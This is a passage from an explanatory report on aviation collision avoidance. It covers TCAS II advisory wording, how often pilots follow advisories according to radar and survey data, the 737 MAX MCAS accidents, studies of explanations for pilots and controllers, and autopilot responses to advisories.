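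This wording replaced version 6.04a's "reduce climb, reduce climb" because some pilots had apparently missed the word "reduce" and climbed faster. *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007), a study for EUROCONTROL, describes a pilot who also climbed faster after hearing the new wording. In March 2003 an Airbus A320 was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and was due to level off at 26,000 ft, 1,000 ft below another aircraft. As it passed 25,000 ft, its crew received an RA to slow the climb to 1,000 ft per minute. The pilot instead increased the climb rate to more than 7,000 ft per minute. The two aircraft passed 300 ft apart vertically and 0.8 NM apart horizontally.

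Incident reports from French airspace in 2004 and 2005 contained 15 cases in which a crew responded the wrong way to this RA and left its assigned altitude. Arino and colleagues used them to estimate the risk of a collision. They began with the rate of wrong responses:

15 ÷ 3.93 million flight hours ≈ 3.8 per million flight hours

In these cases the aircraft passed an average of 550 ft apart vertically and 1.06 NM, or about 6,440 ft, apart horizontally. The team compared these distances with the limits for an NMAC and assumed that one NMAC in ten ends in a collision:

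(100 ÷ 550) × (500 ÷ 6,440) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.0014

Multiplying the two results gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every 15 years in Europe. That is about five times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment.

The second calculation is crude because it uses only the average distances. If the real distances were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, each of the first two fractions would be half as large, and the result would be about 1.3 collisions per billion flight hours, only slightly above the tolerable rate. But the 15 cases are only the reported ones, so wrong responses were probably more common than the calculation assumes.

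### The words and the green band

The display was the main reason for the mistake. It shows the vertical speeds to fly as a green band, which is above zero for a "climb" RA, when the pilot pulls the nose up, and below zero for a "descend" RA, when the pilot pushes it down. But when an RA told a climbing pilot to reduce the climb to 2,000 ft per minute, the band was above zero even though the pilot had to push the nose down. Some pilots reacted only to which side of zero the green was on, so they pulled up.

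Data from one large airline's A320s support this explanation. Fewer than 1% of pilots responded the wrong way when the RA required level flight, compared with 4 to 7% when it required a vertical speed of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft per minute. The spoken words were the same in all these cases, so they cannot explain the difference on their own. But a pilot who had misread the display could not tell from the words that he or she had made a mistake.

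Air France and Lufthansa found that misinterpretations of this RA made up about 5% of all the RAs their pilots received. Both airlines improved their training and warned their crews, but the wrong responses continued. Many training programmes did not include this RA because it was hard to make TCAS II produce it on demand in a simulator.

Arino and colleagues proposed replacing all four versions with a single RA, "level off, level off", which has one display, one spoken message and one correct action. The new RA also fixed a problem that EUROCONTROL describes in its pilot briefing *TCAS II version 7.1*. Pilots who correctly slowed to 500 ft per minute sometimes kept climbing through their assigned altitude because the display was still green, and this could cause an RA in the aircraft above.

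The simpler resolution advisory (RA) gives TCAS II fewer options. In simulations, it slightly increased the collision risk when an aircraft faced two threats at once, because the system could no longer fine-tune the aircraft's vertical speed to pass between them. Such encounters are rare, and the risk fell in other encounters.

### Whether "Level off" worked

The new RA, "level off", did well in tests with people. In November 2006, 19 pilots from seven airlines flew a simulated return trip between Paris and Frankfurt and received up to seven RAs each. The researchers switched between the old and new logic during the flight. The pilots responded to "level off" about as quickly and firmly as to "climb" or "descend", but more slowly and weakly to "adjust vertical speed". Eighteen preferred the new RA and one had no preference.

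One pilot, a native English speaker, responded to the old RA in the wrong direction, descending faster until the other pilot intervened. Poor English therefore cannot have been the cause.

The computer simulations leave out the main benefit of the new "level off" RA, because none of the simulated pilots made the mistake it was meant to prevent. For a realistic mix of equipment and pilots, the risk ratio was 0.220 with version 7, 0.208 with the corrected reversal logic, and 0.205 with "level off" added as well.

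The new wording has not eliminated wrong responses in service. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) describes two aircraft with version 7.1 that were approaching adjacent altitudes on crossing tracks. Both crews received the instruction "level off". One crew descended faster instead, reaching 2,700 ft per minute, and learned of the mistake only from the investigation. The aircraft passed 1,035 ft apart vertically. A correct response would have kept them about 1,290 ft apart.

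A single case does not show how often this happens. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data to study many more. FlightGlobal reports that the study classified a third of all first RAs as flown in the opposite direction after 8 seconds. That figure cannot be compared with the 5% from the two airlines because it comes from radar and covers every type of RA. A fair test would compare the same airline's flight data before and after the change.

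The correction also took a long time to reach the cockpit. It was proposed in 2007, four years after the A320 incident, and EASA was still warning airlines about the old RA in *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009). Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015. In the meantime, crews had to rely on the training that Air France and Lufthansa had already found insufficient.

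Other RAs have similar weaknesses. SKYbrary's *Misinterpretation of TCAS RA Aural Annunciation Messages* lists "monitor vertical speed" and "maintain vertical speed, maintain" among the RAs pilots have misunderstood. ACAS Xa replaces the second with "climb, climb", which at least gives the direction.

### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manuals

Version 7.1 also changed the reversal logic. EUROCONTROL's briefing called this change "transparent for pilots", meaning they would not notice it, and reminded them to respond to a reversal within 2.5 seconds, without asking them to learn the new logic. This was reasonable because the correct response to a reversal is the same whatever caused it. Boeing also left the details of a system out of its manuals, but in that case the pilots had to recognise a failure that nobody had told them was possible.

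Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle is too large. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

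MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. A single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about 10 seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again 5 seconds after they released the switches.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, describes how Boeing asked the FAA in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had extended the system to lower speeds and made it much more powerful. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, in conditions that airline pilots would hardly ever meet. Boeing also had a commercial reason. It wanted pilots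 of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about 4 seconds, using the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

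*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (NTSB, 2019) describes a further weakness in Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond. Boeing simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off.

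### The two accident flights

According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high on 29 October 2018 because of a calibration error. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column at take-off, and the crew also received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who used the trim switches too briefly to offset it. All 189 people on board died. The investigators listed the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training among the contributing factors.

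A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and reached their destination. So pilots could control the failure without knowing about MCAS if they recognised the problem in time.

After the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to use the existing stabiliser procedure. It did not mention MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the directive required, but by then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. After electric trim became available again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.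 All 157 people on board died.

The directive had noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before switching it off, but it did not present this as essential. The crew therefore knew which switches to use but may not have known why the aircraft's state mattered when they used them.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopian investigators' final report (2022) attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but commented that the crew could have recovered with the procedures available at the time. Both could be right, because a procedure that works can still be too difficult for pilots facing several alarms at once.

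### What the law and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The act also directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. The FAA revised its general rules for system safety assessments in August 2024.

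The FAA had already required changes to the MAX itself in a November 2020 directive. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Every MAX pilot must also complete simulator training that includes MCAS and faulty sensor readings. These changes help pilots understand the system and leave them less to work out during a failure.

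### Training for collision avoidance

Pilots can know the correct response to an RA and still be unprepared for the alert. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots seem to react better to real RAs if their instructors did not warn them in training that one was coming. The survey also found gaps in airlines' training. About 5% of the pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an RA reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, and crossing RAs featured in only about 30% of training.

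These figures depend on pilots' own reports, but the second gap could matter more with ACAS Xa, which issues crossing RAs more often in some encounters. An RA that directs a pilot towards an aircraft on the display is hard to trust, and a pilot who first gets one in flight has only a few seconds to overcome that doubt.

### NASA's test of a diversion planner

Explanations given while a system is in use are easier to study when people have minutes to decide. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues) tested a NASA program that recommends an airport and runway when an aircraft cannot land at its destination. Twelve airline pilots at a simulated ground station each completed six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to divert per scenario.

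The pilots used three versions of the program:

- The first gave a recommendation and basic facts, such as the runway's length and distance.
- The second also gave the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, for example 55%.
- The third added the reasons for that figure, such as weather along the route or wind at the runway.

In every version, pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts themselves. The best available airport had a probability of success between 80% and 100% for half of the aircraft, and between 40% and 65% for the other half.

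Pilots' trust, measured by questionnaire, was lowest with the first version and highest with the third. They looked at the weather or charts in more than 60% of cases when they saw only the recommendation, compared with 28 to 44% when they also saw a probability. The reasons made no clear difference to how often they checked.

Pilots also used the probability to decide when to look for alternatives. When the recommended landing was low-risk, they asked about another airport in 74% of cases with the first version, but 38% with the second and 37% with the third. When it was high-risk, they did so in about three-quarters of cases with every version. They apparently believed the program's risk estimate but did not trust it to have found the best airport.

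Transparency had no statistically significant effect on agreement with the recommendations, although the paper's abstract says that agreement rose with it too. Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, which left little room for an increase, and a study of 12 pilots could easily miss a small one.

The experiment also could not show whether explanations led to better decisions. By the program's own calculations, its recommendation was always the best one available, so a pilot who accepted it without checking lost nothing. A useful test would include some bad recommendations and measure how many the pilots caught. Without such a test, the drop in checking could mean either that pilots sensibly saved time or that they would have missed a mistake.

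Higher trust did not necessarily mean better understanding either. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a decision method for the program that was effectively the one it already used.

### When controllers preferred no explanation

Experiments with air traffic controllers have given less encouraging results. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In the European project ARTIMATION, controllers saw a computer's solution to a conflict between aircraft on three different displays. The first showed only the solution. The second added green and red areas for the good and bad options the program had considered. The third added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and advice on what to do if the controller acted late. The controllers preferred the display with no explanation.

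A separate study by Pushparaj and colleagues found the same preference. Explanations affected the controllers' trust and brain activity, but there was no evidence that they made the advice easier to understand. These results do not establish which display would produce the best decisions.

Another European project, MAHALO, compared the effects of explaining advice to controllers and matching it to their own way of working. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. Professional controllers in Italy and Sweden would first solve conflicts themselves so that a program could learn their methods. Some weeks later, they would receive advice based on their own method, their group's method or neither, with different amounts of explanation. The researchers expected both a closer match and more explanation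 to increase acceptance.

Fennedy and colleagues report that how closely the advice matched a controller's own solutions had an effect, while the amount of explanation had no overall effect. Controllers may accept familiar advice because they can check it quickly against their own plan. But acceptance is a poor measure of the advice's quality, since a program that copies a controller will also copy that person's weaker solutions, as Nunes and colleagues acknowledge.

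The results may have been disappointing partly because the explanations didn't address what operators wanted to know. When ARTIMATION used three common methods to explain predicted take-off delays, controllers complained that none of them made clear why the highlighted factors mattered for their work.

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight controllers when they would want an explanation of the computer's advice. All eight wanted one for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Seven did not need one when the advice matched their own assessment. Five thought an explanation unnecessary when they doubted whether to trust the system, and one of these five said a distrustful controller would doubt the explanation too.

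The controllers also ranked reports and talking to supervisors as the least important of the 11 purposes they discussed, and safety as the most important. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant. Still, the answers suggest that much of the demand for explanations comes after the event, when there is time to read them. For live traffic, one controller suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft.

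### What to learn beforehand and what to show during an alert

Sadler and colleagues use a model of transparency with three questions: what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next. In an urgent situation, a person may need answers only to the first and third, because reading the reason could delay the response. An RA leaves even less time, enough for a pilot to take in a direction, a vertical speed and a clear signal when either changes. The spoken message and the display should each be enough to prompt the same action, since a pilot may notice only one.

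Training has to cover anything else that could change the pilot's response. For TCAS II and ACAS Xa, this includes the likely direction of the other aircraft's RA, the situations in which the system gives no alert, and the ways an RA can change. Training can leave out how the rules or the table produced "climb" rather than "descend", because the pilot would have to climb anyway.

A system that acts by itself requires more preparation. Pilots need to know that it exists, which sensors it depends on, and what its failure looks like alongside the other alerts the same fault would cause. They also need to practise stopping it, including any step that must come first. The second Lion Air crew and the Ethiopian crew had no time to learn these things from a manual once the failure began.

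For decisions that take minutes, a single figure for the system's confidence seems more useful than a list of reasons. In NASA's experiment, the figure alone directed pilots' attention to the riskier landings. Designers should test such a figure with wrong recommendations, because pilots who check less when the system is right may also check less when it gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

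## Measuring how pilots respond

Pilots learn in training how to respond to an RA, and the standard pilot in EUROCONTROL's simulations always responds that way. Real pilots do so less reliably. Published figures for how often they follow RAs range from 38% to 99%, depending on the definition of following.

### What counts as following an RA

ICAO expects pilots to start responding to a first RA within 5 seconds and to accelerate at 0.25 g, as TCAS II assumes they will. If the RA then changes, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond, and a reversal or a stronger RA calls for 0.35 g. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives airlines two ways to check a response against these expectations.

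The strict method, Method A in the guide, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a chosen moment with fixed limits. The response to a "climb" RA is classed as "followed" if the aircraft is climbing at 1,201 to 2,200 ft per minute, "not followed" if it is climbing more slowly or flying level, "excessive" if it is climbing faster, and "opposite" if it is descending.

The lenient method, Method B, allows for the time a pilot needs to reach the required speed. An acceleration of 0.25 g changes the vertical speed by about 483 ft per minute every second, so for a first RA

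expected change = 483 ft per minute × (seconds since the RA − 5)

A pilot passes by coming within 300 ft per minute of either the expected or the required speed. A pilot who moves in the right direction by more than 300 ft per minute but still falls short gets the label "weak response".

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute when its pilot hears "level off". After 8 seconds, a pilot who does everything right has had 3 seconds to slow the climb, and is still climbing at about 1,550 ft per minute. The two methods classify four possible pilots as follows:

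| What the pilot does | Climb rate after 8 s (ft per minute) | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds as ICAO expects | 1,550 | Opposite | Followed |
| Slows the climb too gently | 2,400 | Opposite | Weak response |
| Does nothing | 3,000 | Opposite | No response |
| Climbs faster | 3,500 | Opposite | Opposite |

The strict method counts any climb above 500 ft per minute as opposite to this RA, so it does not distinguish a textbook response from a dangerous mistake. After 12 seconds, the first pilot would be level and pass under either method.

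### What European radar recordings show

The best-known figures come from a year of radar data over core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted 1,373 RAs in 1,022 encounters, or one RA every 6,567 flight hours. Two-thirds were "level off". They first applied the strict method, leaving out RAs that ended before the moment of assessment. After other specialists commented on the results, EUROCONTROL added the lenient method:

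| Response to the first RA | Strict, 8 s | Strict, 12 s | Lenient, 8 s | Lenient, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite | 34% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Weak, excessive or none | 28% | 27% | 44% | 45% |

The 34% caused the most alarm. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), said that these crews "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". Drozdowski and Michalski interpreted the figure similarly, writing that about 40% of pilots told to level off had increased their vertical speed. But their criterion also includes pilots who were still reducing their vertical speed. Under the lenient method, which uses the direction of the change, there are almost no opposite responses.

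The lenient method also has a weakness, since it may pass a pilot who starts the wrong way and corrects the mistake within 8 seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a SKYbrary summary of the study, suggests that deciding which method is better may require data recorded on the aircraft.

Even where the strict method is fair, compliance is poor. A pilot in level flight who responds to "climb" as ICAO expects is climbing at about 1,450 ft per minute after 8 seconds, which is enough to pass. Yet pilots followed only 20 to 25% of "climb" and "descend" RAs by that point. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with these RAs never exceeded 30%, even when they lasted 12 or 16 seconds, which is long enough for a pilot descending at 1,500 ft per minute to reach the required climb rate.

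In most of these failures, the aircraft moved too little rather than in the wrong direction. A weak response still helps, but it can use up the safety margin. In the earlier example at 15,000 ft, a standard climb at 1,500 ft per minute gained about 590 ft in 30 seconds. At half that rate, the aircraft would gain only about 300 ft, and TCAS II aims for 400 ft of separation at that altitude.

Pilots also had trouble when the RA changed. Of the 171 second RAs, more than 81% were weaker than the first, and pilots exceeded the required vertical speed in 39% of all second RAs. Many of these pilots had probably just continued the first manoeuvre, for example by still climbing at 1,500 ft per minute after "climb" weakened to "level off". Stronger RAs and reversals matter more for safety. Pilots flew about half of those too weakly or in the wrong direction, though there were only about 30 such cases.

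Radar measures pilots' responses imprecisely. The message that reports an RA can reach the ground up to 3 seconds late, so what is recorded as 8 seconds after the RA may actually be 11, which gives the pilot extra time to respond. The software that smooths radar tracks for controllers can also misjudge an aircraft's vertical speed. The study covers only RAs that crews received, so it misses flights on which TCAS II could not issue them. On an average day, about 50 aircraft flew with TCAS II set to issue TAs only, and 122 flights had the system out of service.

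The recordings are several years old, but the SKYbrary summary still relied on them in its March 2025 revision. According to the summary, the study did not examine why pilots fail to comply.

### American radar and the pilots' own account

American figures look similar to the European ones, but they come from a much easier test than either European method. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites a study in which pilots complied with 41% of "climb" RAs and 59% of "descend" RAs. Pilots passed if they reached 400 ft per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the RAs required 1,500 ft per minute.

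American crews may still have had better reasons for not following an RA, because the FAA makes an exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft. Londner and Moss also report that 12% of RAs came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. A "climb" RA interrupts a landing, which might explain why pilots followed it less often than a "descend" RA.

Pilots themselves report far fewer failures. For EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), 3,800 pilots answered an online survey about the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who said how many RAs they had received, 760 reported one, 395 reported two and 166 reported three or more:

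760 + (2 × 395) + (3 × 166) = 2,048 RAs

In this group, 194 pilots said they had been involved in at least one RA that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely. Only 139 said how many. Applying their answers to all 194 gives about 229 RAs, and 229 ÷ 2,048 is about 11%.

According to the survey, pilots follow 89% of RAs, compared with 38 or 55% in the radar study. Much of the gap comes from weak responses, in which the aircraft moves less than required. About 35% of the pilots who described an RA they had not followed reported a weak response, which corresponds to only 4% of all RAs. The radar study found weak responses to 31% of RAs under the lenient method. The survey implies that pilots did not respond, or did the opposite, in about 6% of RAs, while the radar figure is at most 14%.

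This pattern makes sense if pilots and radar analysts mean different things by "followed". A pilot who hears "climb", climbs at 1,000 ft per minute and passes the other aircraft safely will probably remember following the RA. Unless the airline reviews the flight data, nobody corrects that impression.

Reluctance to report and faulty memory may explain some of the rest. Respondents were asked to admit breaking a rule, and more than a quarter of those who did would not say how often. They were also volunteers, recalling events from up to five years earlier.

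Earlier estimates differed in the same way. IATA searched incident databases for key words and found that crews had not followed 4% of RAs worldwide and 1% in Europe. In European data from 2011, the figure was 35%, as crews flew at the wrong vertical speed in 21% of cases, did not react in 11% and flew in the opposite direction in 3%. That breakdown looks much closer to the lenient radar results than to the strict ones.

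### How much of the failure is misunderstanding

EUROCONTROL divides a response into four stages: noticing the RA, interpreting it, deciding to follow it and carrying it out. A lack of understanding could cause a failure at the second or third stage. The survey's answers point mainly to the decision:

| Reason for not following the RA | Answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or avoided it by eye | 59 |
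| RA ended before the pilot could respond | 20 |
| Too close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust the system | 6 |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Controller's instruction | 5 |
| Heard or saw the other crew responding | 4 |
| Late or incorrect response by the pilot flying | 3 |
| Training had not covered this type of RA | 2 |
| Misread the display | 0 |
| Other | 12 |

EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of these cases potentially legitimate, including most of those near the ground and the RAs that ended too soon. Nearly three-quarters of the rest occurred because the pilots saw the other aircraft.

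A pilot who relies on sight may know the rule and still believe that looking out of the window is safer. That belief can be wrong, as it was for the BAe 146 pilot who met a descending Boeing 747. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the pilot of an RJ100 airliner saw an ultralight and judged that it was already above him, so he descended instead of following a "climb" RA. The ultralight was 200 ft below him. The two aircraft passed 200 ft apart vertically and only 0.07 NM apart horizontally.

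Such pilots understand the RA's instruction but trust their eyes too much. Better training could correct this without explaining the decision logic.

Reliance on sight is most common at low altitude. In pilots' reports, 46% of the RAs they did not follow occurred below 3,000 ft, compared with 13% of those they followed. The radar study found no significant difference between altitudes, but only about 3% of the RAs in this comparison occurred below about 3,000 ft, so it could easily have missed a difference.

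No pilots reported misreading the display, but pilots cannot report a mistake they never noticed, like that of the crew who descended faster after hearing "level off". In the lenient radar results, 1% of responses were opposite to the instruction, which is better evidence that pilots rarely get the direction wrong, at least for long.

Startle could plausibly affect how pilots respond to an RA, but it is hard to measure. At one RA every 6,567 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. The survey found a modest difference that suggests unannounced training helps. Among pilots who had not followed an RA, 58% said their instructors warned them before a simulated one, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs. This difference may also arise because airlines that give warnings train their crews less thoroughly in other ways. The survey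 did not offer startle as an answer, and a startled pilot might simply report responding late.

Short alerts explain 15% of the survey answers but none of the radar results, because the analysts removed every RA shorter than 8 seconds from the radar data.

Past nuisance alerts may matter more than the six answers about distrust suggest. About half of American RAs come from safe encounters, so a pilot who has received several has good reason to look for the other aircraft before acting. Such a pilot would probably give "saw the other aircraft" as the reason for not following an RA. Neither the survey nor the radar study recorded how many unnecessary RAs each pilot had previously received. The introduction of ACAS Xa could test this explanation, because if it is right, compliance should rise with fewer RAs.

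The remaining group, weak handling, is probably the largest in the radar data. These pilots noticed the RA, knew which way to go and began to respond. Some may have moved gently to spare passengers, and others may not have known how far to raise or lower the nose. The guide recommends a pitch change of about 2 degrees at cruising speed and 4 degrees at 250 knots below 10,000 ft. An autopilot that flies the RA would remove much of this problem.

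Few failures therefore seem to come from misunderstanding the instruction itself. Pilots more often misjudge what they can see, or do not realise how much risk a slow response adds. Neither the survey nor the radar data can show how often a pilot rejects an RA because the reason for it is unclear.

### When an RA contradicts the display

One of EUROCONTROL's cases shows how that can happen. A Boeing 777 was descending to 4,000 ft when a Cessna Citation, which had just taken off, climbed through its assigned altitude of 3,000 ft at 3,300 ft per minute. The 777's crew received an RA to descend through the Citation's altitude. The captain saw on the display that the Citation was below, concluded that descending would bring the two aircraft closer, and did not respond. TCAS II called for a faster descent and then, seconds before the aircraft passed, reversed to "climb". They passed 0.5 NM apart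 horizontally and 100 to 200 ft apart vertically.

The captain's reasoning would have been sensible if the Citation had stayed where it was. But at that rate it would climb 1,100 ft in 20 seconds, so TCAS II evidently projected that it would be above the 777 by the time they met. The captain could have understood this RA without knowing the thresholds or formulas, just by knowing that TCAS II compares where the aircraft will be, while the display mainly shows where they are now.

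In the 1990s, Amy Pritchett and John Hansman of MIT studied this kind of disagreement in simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. They found that pilots used different criteria from the alerting system to judge the danger and choose their manoeuvres. A pilot who checked an alert against the display could therefore reject it for reasons that seemed sound. When the display showed the criteria behind the alert, pilots reacted more consistently.

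However, a later study of TCAS itself, Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), found that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme improved it. The two results are compatible, because a display can show more traffic without showing why the system chose a manoeuvre. Training can provide practice as well as understanding, so its success does not establish which of the two the pilots had lacked.

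In their results, pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time that an RA lasted, but this average does not show that they complied fully in only 68% of the runs.

### What 38% compliance would mean for safety

A simple calculation shows why these differences matter. Suppose that a followed RA leaves a risk ratio of 0.125, the figure for TCAS given at the start, and that an ignored one leaves a ratio of 1. If pilots follow 38% of RAs, the overall ratio is

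(0.38 × 0.125) + (0.62 × 1) ≈ 0.67

TCAS would then prevent only a third of near mid-air collisions instead of seven-eighths. The ratio would be about 0.52 with the lenient method's 55% and about 0.22 with the survey's 89%. The apparent risk therefore varies by a factor of three depending on the measure used.

These results don't estimate the real risk, because the calculation treats every response as either perfect or absent, although a weak climb still adds separation and a manoeuvre in the wrong direction can be worse than none. The calculation also leaves out the other aircraft, whose crew may follow their own RA, as in the EUROCONTROL simulations that gave a risk ratio of 0.039 with one unresponsive pilot.

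The most serious problem is that 38% is the average compliance across all RAs, and most of the encounters that triggered them would not have ended in a collision. The risk ratio depends on what pilots do in the few that would have. If pilots mostly ignore RAs when the other aircraft is plainly clear, compliance in dangerous encounters could be much higher. With 90% compliance in those encounters, the ratio would be about 0.21. Compliance could also be lower than average in dangerous encounters, because they are more likely to involve sudden manoeuvres, reversals and conflicting instructions.

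Londner and Moss tried to account for this by estimating, from 80,955 American recordings, how likely pilots are to respond in each kind of encounter. When they simulated dangerous encounters with these estimates, they found that the standard pilot models may underestimate the collision risk.

In the European study, Drozdowski and Michalski found cases in which vertical separation was much smaller because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few to draw a statistical conclusion. Flight recorders would give the exact time of each RA and the pilot's response to it. Airlines already use them to check their own crews, but typically do not share the results. IATA's pooled database held 2,434 RAs from January 2017 to October 2021, and IATA and EUROCONTROL use it to show how often RAs occur and at what altitudes. Such data could also show how well crews followed RAs, especially if analysts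 matched each one with radar data on the other aircraft.

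## Deciding who may override, and when the system should act alone

Many pilots who fail to follow an RA know which way to go but respond too weakly, and an autopilot could fly the manoeuvre for them. Pilots would then have to step in to override the RA, whereas doing nothing is enough to override it when they have to fly it themselves. The table lists three arrangements in order of how much authority they give the machine.

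| Arrangement | If the pilot does nothing | What the pilot must know for an override to help |
|---|---|---|
| The system only advises, as TCAS II does on most airliners | No manoeuvre | Which dangers the system leaves out, such as terrain or a stall |
| The autopilot flies the advice and the pilot can disconnect it, as on many Airbus aircraft | The aircraft manoeuvres | The same, and also what a correct response looks like and whether the autopilot is really flying it |
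| The system acts without the pilot's consent, as on the F-16 fighter | The aircraft manoeuvres, even if the pilot is unconscious | When to switch the system off beforehand, and how to recognise a false activation almost at once |

### When the autopilot flies the RA

Airbus developed its function because pilots responding to a resolution advisory had to fly a precise manoeuvre by following an indicator they rarely used. According to FlightGlobal, they often overreacted.

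Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes how the function works. A TA arms it. The pilot flying announces "TCAS blue", after the colour of the armed mode on the display, and checks that the automatic thrust is on. If an RA follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 ft per minute inside the green band, and the pilot checks that the aircraft reaches the band. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft returns to its selected altitude at 1,000 ft per minute, and the pilot adjusts this to the controller's instructions. The crew still has to tell the controller about the manoeuvre.

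Pilots can also fly the RA by hand, following the flight director, a pair of guidance bars they use on every flight. Botargues adds in *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode* that the bars reappear automatically if the crew had switched them off. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, IFALPA, the pilots' federation, asks for the same choice between autopilot and hand flying, so it does not object to automation as such.

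The autopilot isn't especially quick. The SKYbrary article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* (2022) says that it starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g. In the earlier example at 15,000 ft, a pilot who responded as TCAS II assumes gained about 590 ft in 30 seconds. The slowest autopilot response, which starts after 5 seconds, takes 5.9 seconds to reach 1,700 ft per minute, or 28.3 ft per second. It gains

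(½ × 28.3 × 5.9) + (28.3 × 19.1) ≈ 620 ft

The extra 200 ft per minute more than makes up for the gentler acceleration. So the autopilot does about as well as the standard pilot, and much better than the many real pilots who respond weakly.

SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) describes simulations in which every type of aircraft with TCAS II had a function that responds automatically to resolution advisories (RAs). Automatic responses significantly improved safety when the delay was 4 seconds or less, whatever share of pilots was assumed to follow RAs.

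SESAR also tried issuing RAs 3 seconds later, with an autopilot that responded after 2 seconds. This disrupted air traffic control less, and the autopilot still had as much time to manoeuvre as the standard pilot has today. But a pilot who disconnected the autopilot and took the usual 5 seconds to respond would start manoeuvring 3 seconds later than today and lose about 75 ft of separation. Delaying the alert because the autopilot responds faster therefore makes flying the RA by hand less safe.

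Evidence from service is more limited. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. This shows that crews accept the function, but not how accurately it flew or whether those who disconnected it had good reason. The number of RAs was probably small. If the flights averaged 8 hours and RAs occurred at the European rate of one every 6,567 hours, there were about 160, and crews disconnected the autopilot in about 14.

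In September 2021 about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s had the function switched on, although Airbus says many others only needed it activated. Pilots in a mixed fleet have to know both procedures, and they need the manual one on any aircraft if the function fails.

A second Airbus function acts earlier and attracts less debate. If a TA comes just before the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the autopilot reduces the climb or descent rate, which can prevent a "level off" RA. The pilot has little reason to override this, because the aircraft still flies to the altitude the pilot selected.

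### NASA's automatic ACAS Xr

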